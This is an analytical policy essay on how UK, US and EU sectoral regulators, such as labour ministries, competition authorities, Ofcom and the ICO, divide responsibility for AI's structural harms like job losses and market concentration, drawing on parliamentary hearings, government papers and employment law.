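# Dividing responsibility for AI's structural harms among sectoral regulators

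## Structural harms and how they came to be left to existing regulators

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) largely through public bodies that are older than the technology, such as competition authorities, media regulators, labour ministries and data protection offices, each with its own field and powers. This arrangement is clearest when an AI system breaks or somebody abuses one, because there is then an event to investigate and usually a company or person to hold responsible. But AI can also do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. It can reduce the number of jobs in an occupation, concentrate a market in a few large firms, or change how citizens form their political opinions. There is an open dispute in the UK and the US, and under rather different law in the European Union (EU), over whether the existing bodies can handle such harms by each dealing with its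 own part, or whether somebody has to watch the whole.

### Harm without a fault or a culprit

Much of the vocabulary for structural harms comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that policy discussions sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. In misuse, a person puts a working system to a bad purpose, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the engineer or the wrongdoer, when the causes often reach much further back. They compared AI with the railways of 1914, which neither malfunctioned nor were misused. On one prominent but contested reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to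 mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and so helped to start and widen the First World War.

Structural risks differ from accidents and misuse in that changing one person's behaviour would barely reduce them, since the next person would face the same pressures. The risk of an accident or misuse would fall substantially if the careless engineer or malicious user behaved differently.

Jobs are the plainest example. A payroll company finds that software does a clerk's work for less money, and it stops replacing clerks who retire. Its rivals do the same or lose customers. After some years the town has far fewer office jobs, even though the software made no mistakes and every manager acted lawfully. In markets, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention increasing returns to scale. If AI works better or more cheaply the bigger its owner is, small companies fall behind without anyone cheating. They offer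 no example of structural harm to public debate, since their fake videos count as misuse, but one is easy to construct. Suppose people routinely ask a chatbot about local politics, and it answers accurately from newspaper reports. Fewer of them visit the newspapers' own sites, so the newspapers earn less and employ fewer reporters, and eventually less gets reported about the council.

Some accidents also have structural causes. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash would ordinarily be classified as an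 accident, but competitive pressure contributed to it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore treat structure as a way of looking at risks, some of which are also accidents or misuse. In the narrower sense that matters for dividing up regulation, *structural harm* is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, markets or institutions, without a malfunction or a malicious user.

The two were fairly hopeful about domestic remedies. They wrote that a country's legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures that everyone is under, and that the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. They did not discuss what happens when responsibility for those pressures is split between agencies.

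### Remits, and rules for one sector or for all AI

A *sectoral regulator* is a public body with legal powers over one industry or one kind of harm. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and Ofcom covers communications and online safety. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, each deal with one kind of harm across industries, so the word "sectoral" is slightly loose for them. Labour ministries also count, though many regulate little. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that at least 13 UK regulators had remits relating to AI, none of them dedicated to it.

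A regulator's *remit* is the set of matters on which it may lawfully act, so a regulator may see a problem that it has no power to address. The remit of the UK's medicines regulator, for instance, covers medical devices, which very likely include AI software with a medical purpose. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that such software must meet the device regulations before it goes on the market. If a clothes shop uses the same underlying model in its customer service chat, the medicines regulator has no power over that use.

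A rule for one sector applies to a particular use of AI and is enforced by people who know that use, while a rule for all AI applies to the technology itself. The EU went some way towards a general rule with its AI Act of 2024, which applies across industries and sets heavier duties for the uses that legislators considered riskier. A general rule can cover uses that no existing regulator oversees, but it has to suit both hospitals and clothes shops. Neither kind of rule necessarily addresses structural harm. A law could apply to every AI system in the country and still require only that each one be safe and fair, and the payroll company's software would meet that requirement.

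### The white paper of March 2023

The UK made its choice under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy, from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their remits:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
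- people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and how the system reaches its decisions
- systems should be fair, and should respect people's legal rights
- somebody identifiable should answer for each system
- people whom a decision harms should be able to challenge it and have it put right

The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but kept the option of dropping the duty if monitoring showed no need for it.

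The department's main reason was that the risk of AI depends on how it is used. Software that detects superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk even in critical infrastructure, so officials thought it disproportionate to class all AI there as high-risk. They argued that a new AI regulator would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with existing expert bodies.

Nearly all of the five principles concern a single system or decision, which makes them awkward to apply to structural harm. They cover, for example, whether a system is robust and whether the people it affects can find out how it works and contest its decisions. Fairness comes closest to an exception, because the department's definition also covers "unfair market outcomes". In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, acknowledged that some people feared AI would displace jobs, and responded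 with a vision in which it takes over monotonous tasks and leaves teachers more time to teach. She did not use the foreword to give any regulator the task of bringing that about.

The department recognised that regulators' remits leave gaps. Britain secured road safety by licensing human drivers, a structure that no longer fits once software does the driving. Officials cited this as a problem that regulators could not solve alone. A 2022 policy paper had proposed only a small coordinating layer, and responses from more than 130 organisations and individuals pointed to a need for more monitoring and coordination. So the white paper listed *central functions* for government officials to carry out. They would monitor how the framework performed, assess AI risks across the economy, watch for emerging trends, analyse gaps, support test schemes for new products, educate businesses and citizens,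 and keep UK rules compatible with those abroad.

Risk assessment is the function that matters most here. Its staff would keep a "society-wide AI risk register", help to settle who was responsible for contested risks, and make sure somebody acted on risks that didn't clearly fall within a single regulator's remit. In principle, the team could have considered the payroll clerks and the newspapers together, but it would have had no enforcement powers. If a serious risk fell into a legal gap, regulators and government would have to work out new legislation or a change to somebody's remit.

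### What is left of the central functions

The start was slow. Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024) recounts evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in November 2023, which suggested that regulators "did not appear to know what was happening" with the promised teams. But DSIT had set up a Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) that autumn.

In February 2024 the government answered its consultation with further promises, including £10 million to build regulators' capabilities and a review of gaps in their powers and remits, according to Mayer Brown's *A principles-based approach* (2024). Ministers also told the Commons that they would form a steering committee with key regulators and consult on the risk register, in a statement on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament (2024). The scheme at least named effects on work. Steptoe's *UK articulates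 pro-innovation approach to AI* reports that the government made "societal harms", including workforce issues, one of three broad categories of AI risk. The funding was small. Wiggin's *AI Governance* quotes a Commons committee's calculation that, split evenly among 14 regulators, it would give each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

DSIT said in early 2024, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that it would begin publishing the register that spring. By December a Labour government was in office and a peer was asking whether the register would be published at all. Lord Vallance, the minister who replied in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), confirmed that CAIRF maintained a register covering national security, the economy and society. He gave no publication date, and wrote that ministers were considering how to "engage the wider public" on AI risks.

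The gap review seems to have made less progress. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that he had not seen "a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'", according to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said the government had instead considered harms one at a time, and had found and acted on a gap in online safety. He could not speak for regulators outside his department. He said his portfolio included labour market effects and a future of work unit, so the government was looking at jobs, but as a separate subject.

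In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT itself. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, online safety and disinformation to the culture department, and science and innovation to the business department, but does not mention CAIRF. The chair of a new AI Taskforce reports directly to the prime minister, but the taskforce's remit in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* covers growth, public services and adoption, and does not include monitoring risks across sectors. In September, seven weeks after the break-up, the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) still encouraged departments to share their logs of AI risks with "DSIT's" CAIRF team. An earlier copy from GDS, the government's digital service, has the same wording, so the sentence may be a leftover and is weak evidence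 that the team survives.

The functions that help companies have fared better. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025) describes a free joint advice service for innovators, piloted by four regulators. The UK government's *Regulatory Innovation Office one year on* presents an office that supports regulators as part of a drive for pro-growth regulation. On the reorganisation, Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* argues that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, and that three departments with wider briefs will find coordination harder. Her main concern is the adoption of AI in public services, but the same argument applies to AI's harms. The new arrangement does put AI policy closer to the prime minister, which might help if anyone there were responsible for identifying those harms.

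### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Central government also has a body that studies AI models directly. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported its creation as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and a plan for it to work with CAIRF and pass on what it learned about the most advanced systems. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then secretary of state at DSIT, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute.

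Kyle set out his reasons on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was addressing those issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meant to ensure that the country adopts AI safely and responsibly. In his written statement of the same day, which a minister repeated in the Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he cited the same two programmes and presented the new name as a better label for what the staff had always done.

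Kyle gave bias (with discrimination, in the statement) and freedom of speech as examples. His "such as" leaves the list open, but he didn't mention job losses or market power, either to exclude them or to hand them to someone else. His words therefore don't show that the UK stopped watching for structural harm with the renaming. Bias is in any case usually a fault in a particular system. It is clearer that the two programmes he pointed to were poorly placed to pick up structural harm, since one looks for fixes to biased systems and the other is about adopting AI responsibly.

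The AI Security Institute now describes its work as testing leading models before and after launch, researching ways to reduce risks, and funding outside researchers. That does not rule out studying effects on society, but testing a model is a poor way to observe a labour market. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when an MP asked in January 2026 about AI's potential impact on society, Narayan discussed security risks and the evidence the institute was gathering on them. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, another minister is reported as telling the Lords that month that the institute's findings would inform the existing regulators.

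### The US, and the two positions

The US divides responsibility in a similar way, though no single document established the division. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so federal agencies use the powers they already hold. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice cover competition, the Department of Labor covers employment, and the Federal Election Commission covers campaign finance. In July 2024 the two competition agencies joined the CMA and the European Commission in a statement on generative AI, which Bird & Bird summarise. The four authorities were concerned that a few firms might control the inputs that everyone else needs.

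Defenders of the division argue that each regulator knows its own field, already has powers and staff, and can act sooner than a new general regulator. DSIT made this case in 2023, and *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), an academic assessment, accepted that a sector-led approach could produce rules well suited to their context. Defenders acknowledge the gaps but argue that Parliament can close them one at a time, as ministers set out to do when they found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act.

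Critics answer that some harms don't fall under any one regulator, and that each regulator may judge its own part tolerable while nobody assesses the total. The Royal Statistical Society told the government in 2023 that splitting responsibilities "does not meet the scale of the challenge", though it mainly wanted a clear framework for all sectors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator. The most serious version of this concern is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

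## The case for leaving each harm to its own regulator

The first argument for sectoral regulation is that AI does harm in settings where existing regulators already have knowledge and powers, such as recruitment, where a hiring tool may be biased, and clinics, where a diagnostic tool may be faulty. A single AI regulator would have no obvious limit to its remit, because people can use AI for almost anything. Dividing the work among many regulators also means that a company has to win over all of them to escape control, and that one regulator's mistake stays in one sector and is easier to undo.

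British governments of both main parties have accepted this argument. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to 2018, well before the white paper. Lord Harper, who sat in Sunak's cabinet, still opposes a single AI regulator and wants existing ones to weigh AI's risks against growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A Labour minister told the Lords that AI is already regulated on "a context-specific approach" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). In December 2026 Labour's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, repeated that Britain relies on sector-based oversight and called mandatory independent checks before a product's release "counter-productive" (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

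Ministers have not ruled out further regulation of the most powerful models. A government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026), and Narayan (2026) told a Commons committee chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government now wants international agreement before any domestic AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). None of these statements suggests a change in who deals with jobs, markets or the media.

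### Where the harm happens

On 4 February 2026, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told MPs and peers about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). The EHRC supported his legal case, which he could not have afforded alone. The same failure would have been a nuisance if the software had been sorting his holiday photographs, but it was a matter of discrimination because it kept him from working. The EHRC, which enforces the Equality Act, could therefore take it up without any special rule about AI.

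The committee accepted that harm appears at the point of use, but doubted that responsibility should stay there. In its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it objected that companies that develop AI can pass liability on to those that deploy it, who often have less power and are worse placed to spot the risks. A flaw in one widely used model can appear in hundreds of workplaces, and correcting it in each one is slow. Computer Weekly reported that witnesses had already warned the inquiry about AI's "highly scalable harms".

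That objection depends on a flaw in the software. The payroll clerks' case is harder because every copy works. Suppose a regulator acts only when a single use of AI does harm above some threshold *t*, and each of *n* employers causes harm *h*, which is smaller than *t*. The regulator never acts, yet the total harm, *n* × *h*, grows with every employer that buys the software. *Cumulative harm* is harm that is large in total although each contribution is too small to trigger action. "Harm occurs where AI is used" is still true of it in a weak sense, since every lost post belonged to a particular office. But an inspector who visited that office would find only that the employer had lawfully bought software and a clerk had retired.

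Defenders can reasonably answer that sectoral regulators don't have to work one use at a time. A competition authority examining a merger looks at the whole market, and a small purchase can matter because of what the buyer already owns. So a regulator can add up the harm within its own field, as long as the law lets it act on the total. The claim about location therefore holds up fairly well for market power. For jobs, it depends on whether anyone has such a power. It helps least when the parts of a harm lie in different fields, because no regulator's total then includes them all.

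### Knowing the field

Baroness Lloyd, a business minister, told the Lords in March 2026 that sector-specific regulators "have the expertise to look at how AI is affecting the companies they regulate", according to Parallel Parliament's *EU Digital Services Act and Regulation Debate* (2026).

Another of Stephenson's examples shows why such knowledge matters. The tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some might have returned through the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland, so the data missed their return. Someone who knew how families travel and claim benefits might think of that border much sooner than an expert in machine learning would. However, Stephenson also listed social security among the less well regulated areas, so although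 the knowledge existed, there was no strong regulator to apply it.

A regulator can also know its sector well without understanding AI. Ofcom told the committee that it had about 100 technology experts, around 60 of them in AI and machine learning, but other regulators have far less money for hiring. Lord Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, argues that several regulators with no expertise in AI "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". Even in finance, where regulators are experienced and well staffed, the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that their approach gives firms "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*. These complaints weaken the case for the regulators as they are now, but a central team could lend them specialists without taking over their powers. Ofcom already gets some help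 of this kind from the AI Security Institute, because it has no powers over model developers.

Addressing structural harm requires knowledge beyond the expertise about companies that Lloyd described. A regulator may understand every payroll firm in the country and still not know what will happen to the clerks, because the firms don't know either.

### Powers that already exist

Existing regulators have the practical advantage of being able to act now. Under a 2025 data law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is gaining powers to require technical reports and, for the first time, to compel witnesses. Ofcom can levy large fines and ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service, though it had not yet sought such an order. At the time of the hearing, it was investigating the social media platform X over its chatbot Grok, partly over whether X had taken proper account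 of people's privacy. The ICO was working on the same matter. Parliament had earlier chosen speed over creating a new regulator for online harms. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the government first proposed a new body and then gave the job to Ofcom.

In April 2023, four US agencies declared that their existing legal powers apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. A lender that unlawfully rejects applicants, for example, cannot excuse itself by blaming an algorithm. Five more departments, including Labor, joined the statement a year later.

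The pledge did not last. All four officials who issued it left office within weeks of President Trump's return in January 2025. That April he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if unintended. Those rules matter a great deal for algorithms because an algorithm has no intent to prove. The agencies kept their powers, since Congress had not repealed the underlying statutes, but those powers were of little use while the order stood.

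Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the existing powers were too weak even before that. In *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (2023), he proposed that Congress let agencies demand data and documents about algorithms in their own fields, and write rules for the systems that most influence people's access to opportunities and services such as jobs, education and health care. He left this work to the agencies because such systems differ so much between fields. Congress has not enacted the plan. Engler's case for sectoral regulation is more candid than the British one because he acknowledges that a regulator can know its field and still lack the legal power to inspect an algorithm.

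Nearly all of these powers, including the ones Engler wanted to add, suit cases in which somebody has broken a rule or a system has treated someone badly. When a structural harm involves no offence, a regulator can't issue a fine and needs powers that don't depend on an offence, such as the power to block a merger. Its ability to address such harms therefore depends on whether it can act against lawful conduct, not just on how many investigators and penalties it has.

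### A technology with no clear edge

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, made the main counter-argument at the February hearing. She told the regulators that medicines are also big business, provide many jobs and can do enormous good or a lot of damage, and that no developed country would go without a specific medicines regulator. She asked whether any of the three bodies could approve or refuse a new AI product before its launch, and none could.

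Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the right approach depends on which technology AI resembles. Governments would normally leave a general-purpose technology like electricity to the sectors where its effects are most acute, he said, but something more specific may be necessary if AI is more like pharmaceuticals. Stephenson added that AI "is not one thing", since the term covers both live facial recognition and ChatGPT. Three weeks later Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI "is not medicine" and is much more like the internet. In his view, a company's legal responsibilities are the same whether it uses AI or linear regression, a long-established statistical method.

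Ministers have the stronger argument on one point. A medicines regulator approves a drug for a stated condition, after trials on people who have it, whereas a chatbot has no comparable stated use. But lawmakers can still define which systems need extra regulation. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, initially defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ritchie and colleagues would create a regulator for the development of the most advanced AI only, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants prior approval only for systems with a high risk of harming human rights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, even treats generality as part of the problem, distinguishing frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes.

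These boundaries would not help the payroll clerks, because the software that replaces them may be cheap and unremarkable. A regulator with enforcement powers over structural harm would need a remit about as wide as the economy, and the ministers' objection is strongest against that kind of body. It is much weaker against a body that only monitors and reports, because such a body can study the whole economy without having power over it.

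Medicine also shows that prior approval can do little about cumulative harm. A regulator may be right to approve an antibiotic that cures the patients who take it, yet its use by millions of people breeds resistant bacteria. Trials measure what the drug does for each patient, not the resistance that builds up across all of them. Similarly, a test of the payroll software before its release would have shown that it could process payroll, but would not have revealed its cumulative harm.

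Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, drew a comparison with factory regulation. Early laws to protect children in Britain's mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that when technology changes the balance of power, a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. The example gives some support to the sectoral approach, since the inspectors supervised mills rather than steam engines. But the inspectorate was a new body, doing a job that nobody had done before.

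### What the regulators asked for

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that the regulators at the February hearing favoured a coordinating body over a single super-regulator. In the transcript, the regulators are more guarded. Only Breeze mentioned a coordinating body, saying that if there were one, Ofcom would want it to delegate whatever fell within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work, and accepted that areas such as social security might need additional regulation. William Malcolm of the ICO did not say whether he wanted an AI regulator, although he later called questions about regulating models "legitimate". Breeze and Stephenson both called the matter a live debate.

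None of the three rejected a single regulator outright, and none called for a coordinating body. They mostly defended their ability to do their own jobs, as one would expect of organisations that might lose work to a new body. Regulators had similarly assured an earlier Commons committee that they were well placed, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* remarks that they did so "dutifully".

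Early in the session, Breeze said he could not immediately think of anything that none of the three regulators covered, apart from new products at the edge of Ofcom's remit, such as some chatbots. Later, Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, asked him about false or misleading content that is legal. Breeze said that Ofcom had no power over it unless it fell under the rules protecting children, and that he knew of no UK organisation that did. His first answer was sincere, but people who work within a remit all day tend to think of gaps as things just outside it, and he mentioned this larger gap only when asked about a particular harm.

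The hearing also provides limited evidence on structural harm, because the witnesses came from bodies that deal with equality, personal data and communications. Neither the CMA nor anyone responsible for employment policy gave evidence.

### Capture and correction

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Companies could focus their lobbying on a single AI regulator, and its failure would leave every sector exposed. Critics of rules for frontier models have similarly complained that such rules would centralise power. Separate regulators should be harder to capture together, because a bank's supervisor and a communications regulator deal with different firms and have different ways of working.

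That protection is weaker when the same few companies supply AI to every sector, and when every regulator depends on the same government. Regulators must now consider growth, and in January 2025 ministers replaced the head of the CMA because they found its plans for growth insufficient. In the US, a change of president altered the priorities behind the joint statement. Companies can also exploit dispersal. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, told parliamentarians that regulators needed better ways to share information, so that technology firms could not go "forum shopping or running one regulator against another". Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that Microsoft and Meta have both praised Britain's general approach to AI. Their praise suggests that they don't find the arrangement very threatening, though it doesn't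 show capture, since a sensible policy might please them too.

The claim that mistakes are easier to correct has better support. When ministers moved to close the Online Safety Act's gap on chatbots, no other regulator had to change anything. Under a single statute for all AI, the same change could have reopened arguments about hospitals and banks. But governments can be slow to start correcting a problem. Stephenson pointed out that live facial recognition was first used in 2016 and that the government was only now looking into regulating it. A slow loss of office jobs would be easier to overlook than facial recognition, which was visible and had drawn well-known complaints.

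### An argument made for unfair decisions

Much of this case took shape in debates about bias, transparency and privacy. ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reports that in 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, told the government that Britain did not need a new AI regulator. The committee was examining public bodies' use of AI, and it worried mainly about transparency and biased data. The American joint statement had discrimination in its title, and Engler was writing about decisions that shape individual lives. In all of these cases, a system has treated a particular person badly, and a regulator can request the records of that person's case.

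Some policymakers had thought about structural harm. Ritchie and colleagues record that in 2018 a Lords committee was worried about the dominance of a few technology companies, and they list labour market disruption among the concerns behind the government's 2021 AI strategy. But the reasons for relying on existing regulators stayed the same while the list of harms grew. Ministers seldom explained why a method for dealing with unfair decisions would also work when an occupation shrinks.

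In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, powerful but likely to spread through the economy over decades because organisations change slowly. If so, institutions have time to adapt, and drastic central control could do more harm than good. They put much of the defence against misuse downstream of the models, in the places where an attack would land. Their general remedy is resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. In a follow-up guide that September, they maintained the thesis and stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

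Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, job losses, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press become more important than the catastrophes that dominate much discussion of AI. Their argument supports existing institutions because it implies they will have time to respond, so it is most open to challenge on the speed of change. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. This doesn't refute the essay, because what models can do may be well ahead of what offices do with them. But even slow change helps a regulator only if it has some way to measure the change and some power to respond. Ritchie and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the British approach, expect regulators to have a "limited but important role" if AI substantially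 disrupts labour markets.

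## What labour ministries and competition authorities can do about AI's economic effects

Labour ministries have some ways to measure AI's effect on jobs but very little power to respond to it. Competition authorities have unusually strong powers, which in the UK include breaking up a company that has broken no law, but they may use them only to protect competition.

### Measuring the labour market

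The UK government's main attempt to measure AI's effect on jobs is its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, published in January 2026. It reports that around 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or help with, compared with about 60% in the US. Roughly half of those UK workers have jobs in which AI seems more likely to assist than replace them, for instance because mistakes have serious consequences or the work involves responsibility for other people. The rest are more exposed to replacement. These figures are International Monetary Fund estimates of what AI could do in principle, and officials warned that researchers had done little to check such estimates against what later happened to the jobs.

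The data suggested that AI might be reducing hiring. Between 2022 and 2025, job adverts fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in those with low exposure. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in one year. But officials cautioned against blaming AI yet, because employers in exposed occupations may not have adopted it, and because exposed industries, such as finance and professional services, are unusually sensitive to interest rates, which began to rise before ChatGPT was available. Danish researchers with detailed workplace data had found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI every day. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from it about the much more capable systems that employers can buy now.

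The assessment accompanied the launch of a new AI and the Future of Work Unit, which the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) had recommended a year before. The unit has a panel of experts from business and trade unions, and its task is to advise on when new policies are needed, according to the UK government's announcement, which also raised a target for AI training to 10 million workers this decade. In June the unit became part of an AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and DSIT. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute studies productivity, firms and the distribution of income as well as jobs. That makes it one of the few places in government where somebody might connect these subjects, though DSIT, one of the two departments running it, was broken up a month later.

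The unit can't give orders to employers. It planned to track vacancies in exposed occupations, how people early in their careers were faring and the tax base, among other things, but in January the measures were still under development and none had a threshold at which a minister would have to act. Publication also depended on agreement across government. The employment minister, Diana Johnson, said in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits, had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment. PoliticsHome reports that she added that the government was monitoring the data and planning for a range of outcomes. Another department had the job of assessing the impact, which makes her answer less damning than it sounds, but the ministry that would have to support the unemployed was still relying on that department's analysis.

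The US Department of Labor has a similar role. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it to lead a federal effort to evaluate AI's effect on workers. The department's *AI Workforce Hub* describes the result as a research and development lab that will combine public and private data. FedScoop reports that its partners include the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau.

"The government does not have the data," acting labor secretary Keith Sonderling said in August, in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). His department has signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others, which share information on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. The companies probably know more than anyone else, but they also sell the products whose effects the department wants to measure, and a memorandum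 is a much weaker tool than a legal power to demand records. The official alternative, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys, is getting worse because fewer and fewer people and firms respond.

Sonderling expects AI to assist workers and create more jobs than it destroys, and his department's remedies fit that view. It counts 530,000 active apprentices, about half of Trump's goal, and offers AI literacy tools and hiring guidance, according to GovCIO's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. Training is a sensible response if clerks can move into other work that employers want done, but it helps much less if employers need fewer people overall. Economists disagree about which will happen. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* presents both the view that near-term effects will be modest and warnings of large-scale disruption within one to five years.

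### What an employer must do before cutting jobs

Employment law doesn't treat automation as a wrong. Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a redundancy occurs when a business's need for employees to do a particular kind of work has ceased or diminished. Dismissing payroll clerks after installing software that does their work fits this definition almost perfectly, and redundancy is a potentially fair reason for dismissal. A tribunal can examine whether the employer consulted people and selected them fairly, but it will not normally question the decision to employ fewer clerks.

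An employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must notify the government and consult the workers' representatives about ways to avoid the dismissals. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer plans 100 or more. The employer can go ahead with the dismissals if it consults properly, but if it doesn't consult, it may owe each worker up to 180 days' pay, a maximum that Parliament recently doubled.

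American law requires less of employers. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A layoff generally counts if it affects at least 50 people at one site and they make up at least a third of its workforce. The Act does not require employers to discuss alternatives, and the Department of Labor does not enforce it. Workers have to sue, and they can recover up to 60 days' pay and benefits for the notice they did not get.

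Labour inspectors' enforcement powers mostly protect people who still have jobs. They can recover unpaid wages, including when payroll software underpays a warehouse worker, and safety inspectors can make an employer fix a dangerous machine. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by December 2026, goes further in regulating how software manages people. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, but it does not prevent platforms from using fewer workers.

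Germany comes closer to giving workers a say over automation itself. If a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change, which can include fundamentally new working methods, it has to negotiate with its works council, which employees elect. The council can force the company to compensate workers who lose out, through a "social plan", but not to abandon the change. The firmest limits on automation have come from private bargaining. In 2025, the union of dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a contract that bans fully automated terminals and requires employers to add jobs when they bring in some new cranes. Payroll clerks have far less leverage than dockworkers, who can close a port.

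### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Suppose an office employs 100 payroll clerks, and eight retire or find other work each year. If the employer stops replacing them, 60 remain after five years. The employer has dismissed nobody, so it has no redundancies to consult about and no notice to file. The 40 people who would have been hired as replacements lose out without knowing that they would have got the jobs.

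Something similar may be happening across the US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. At the 2005 to 2019 growth rate, the country would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million, or roughly 4.5%, fewer. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

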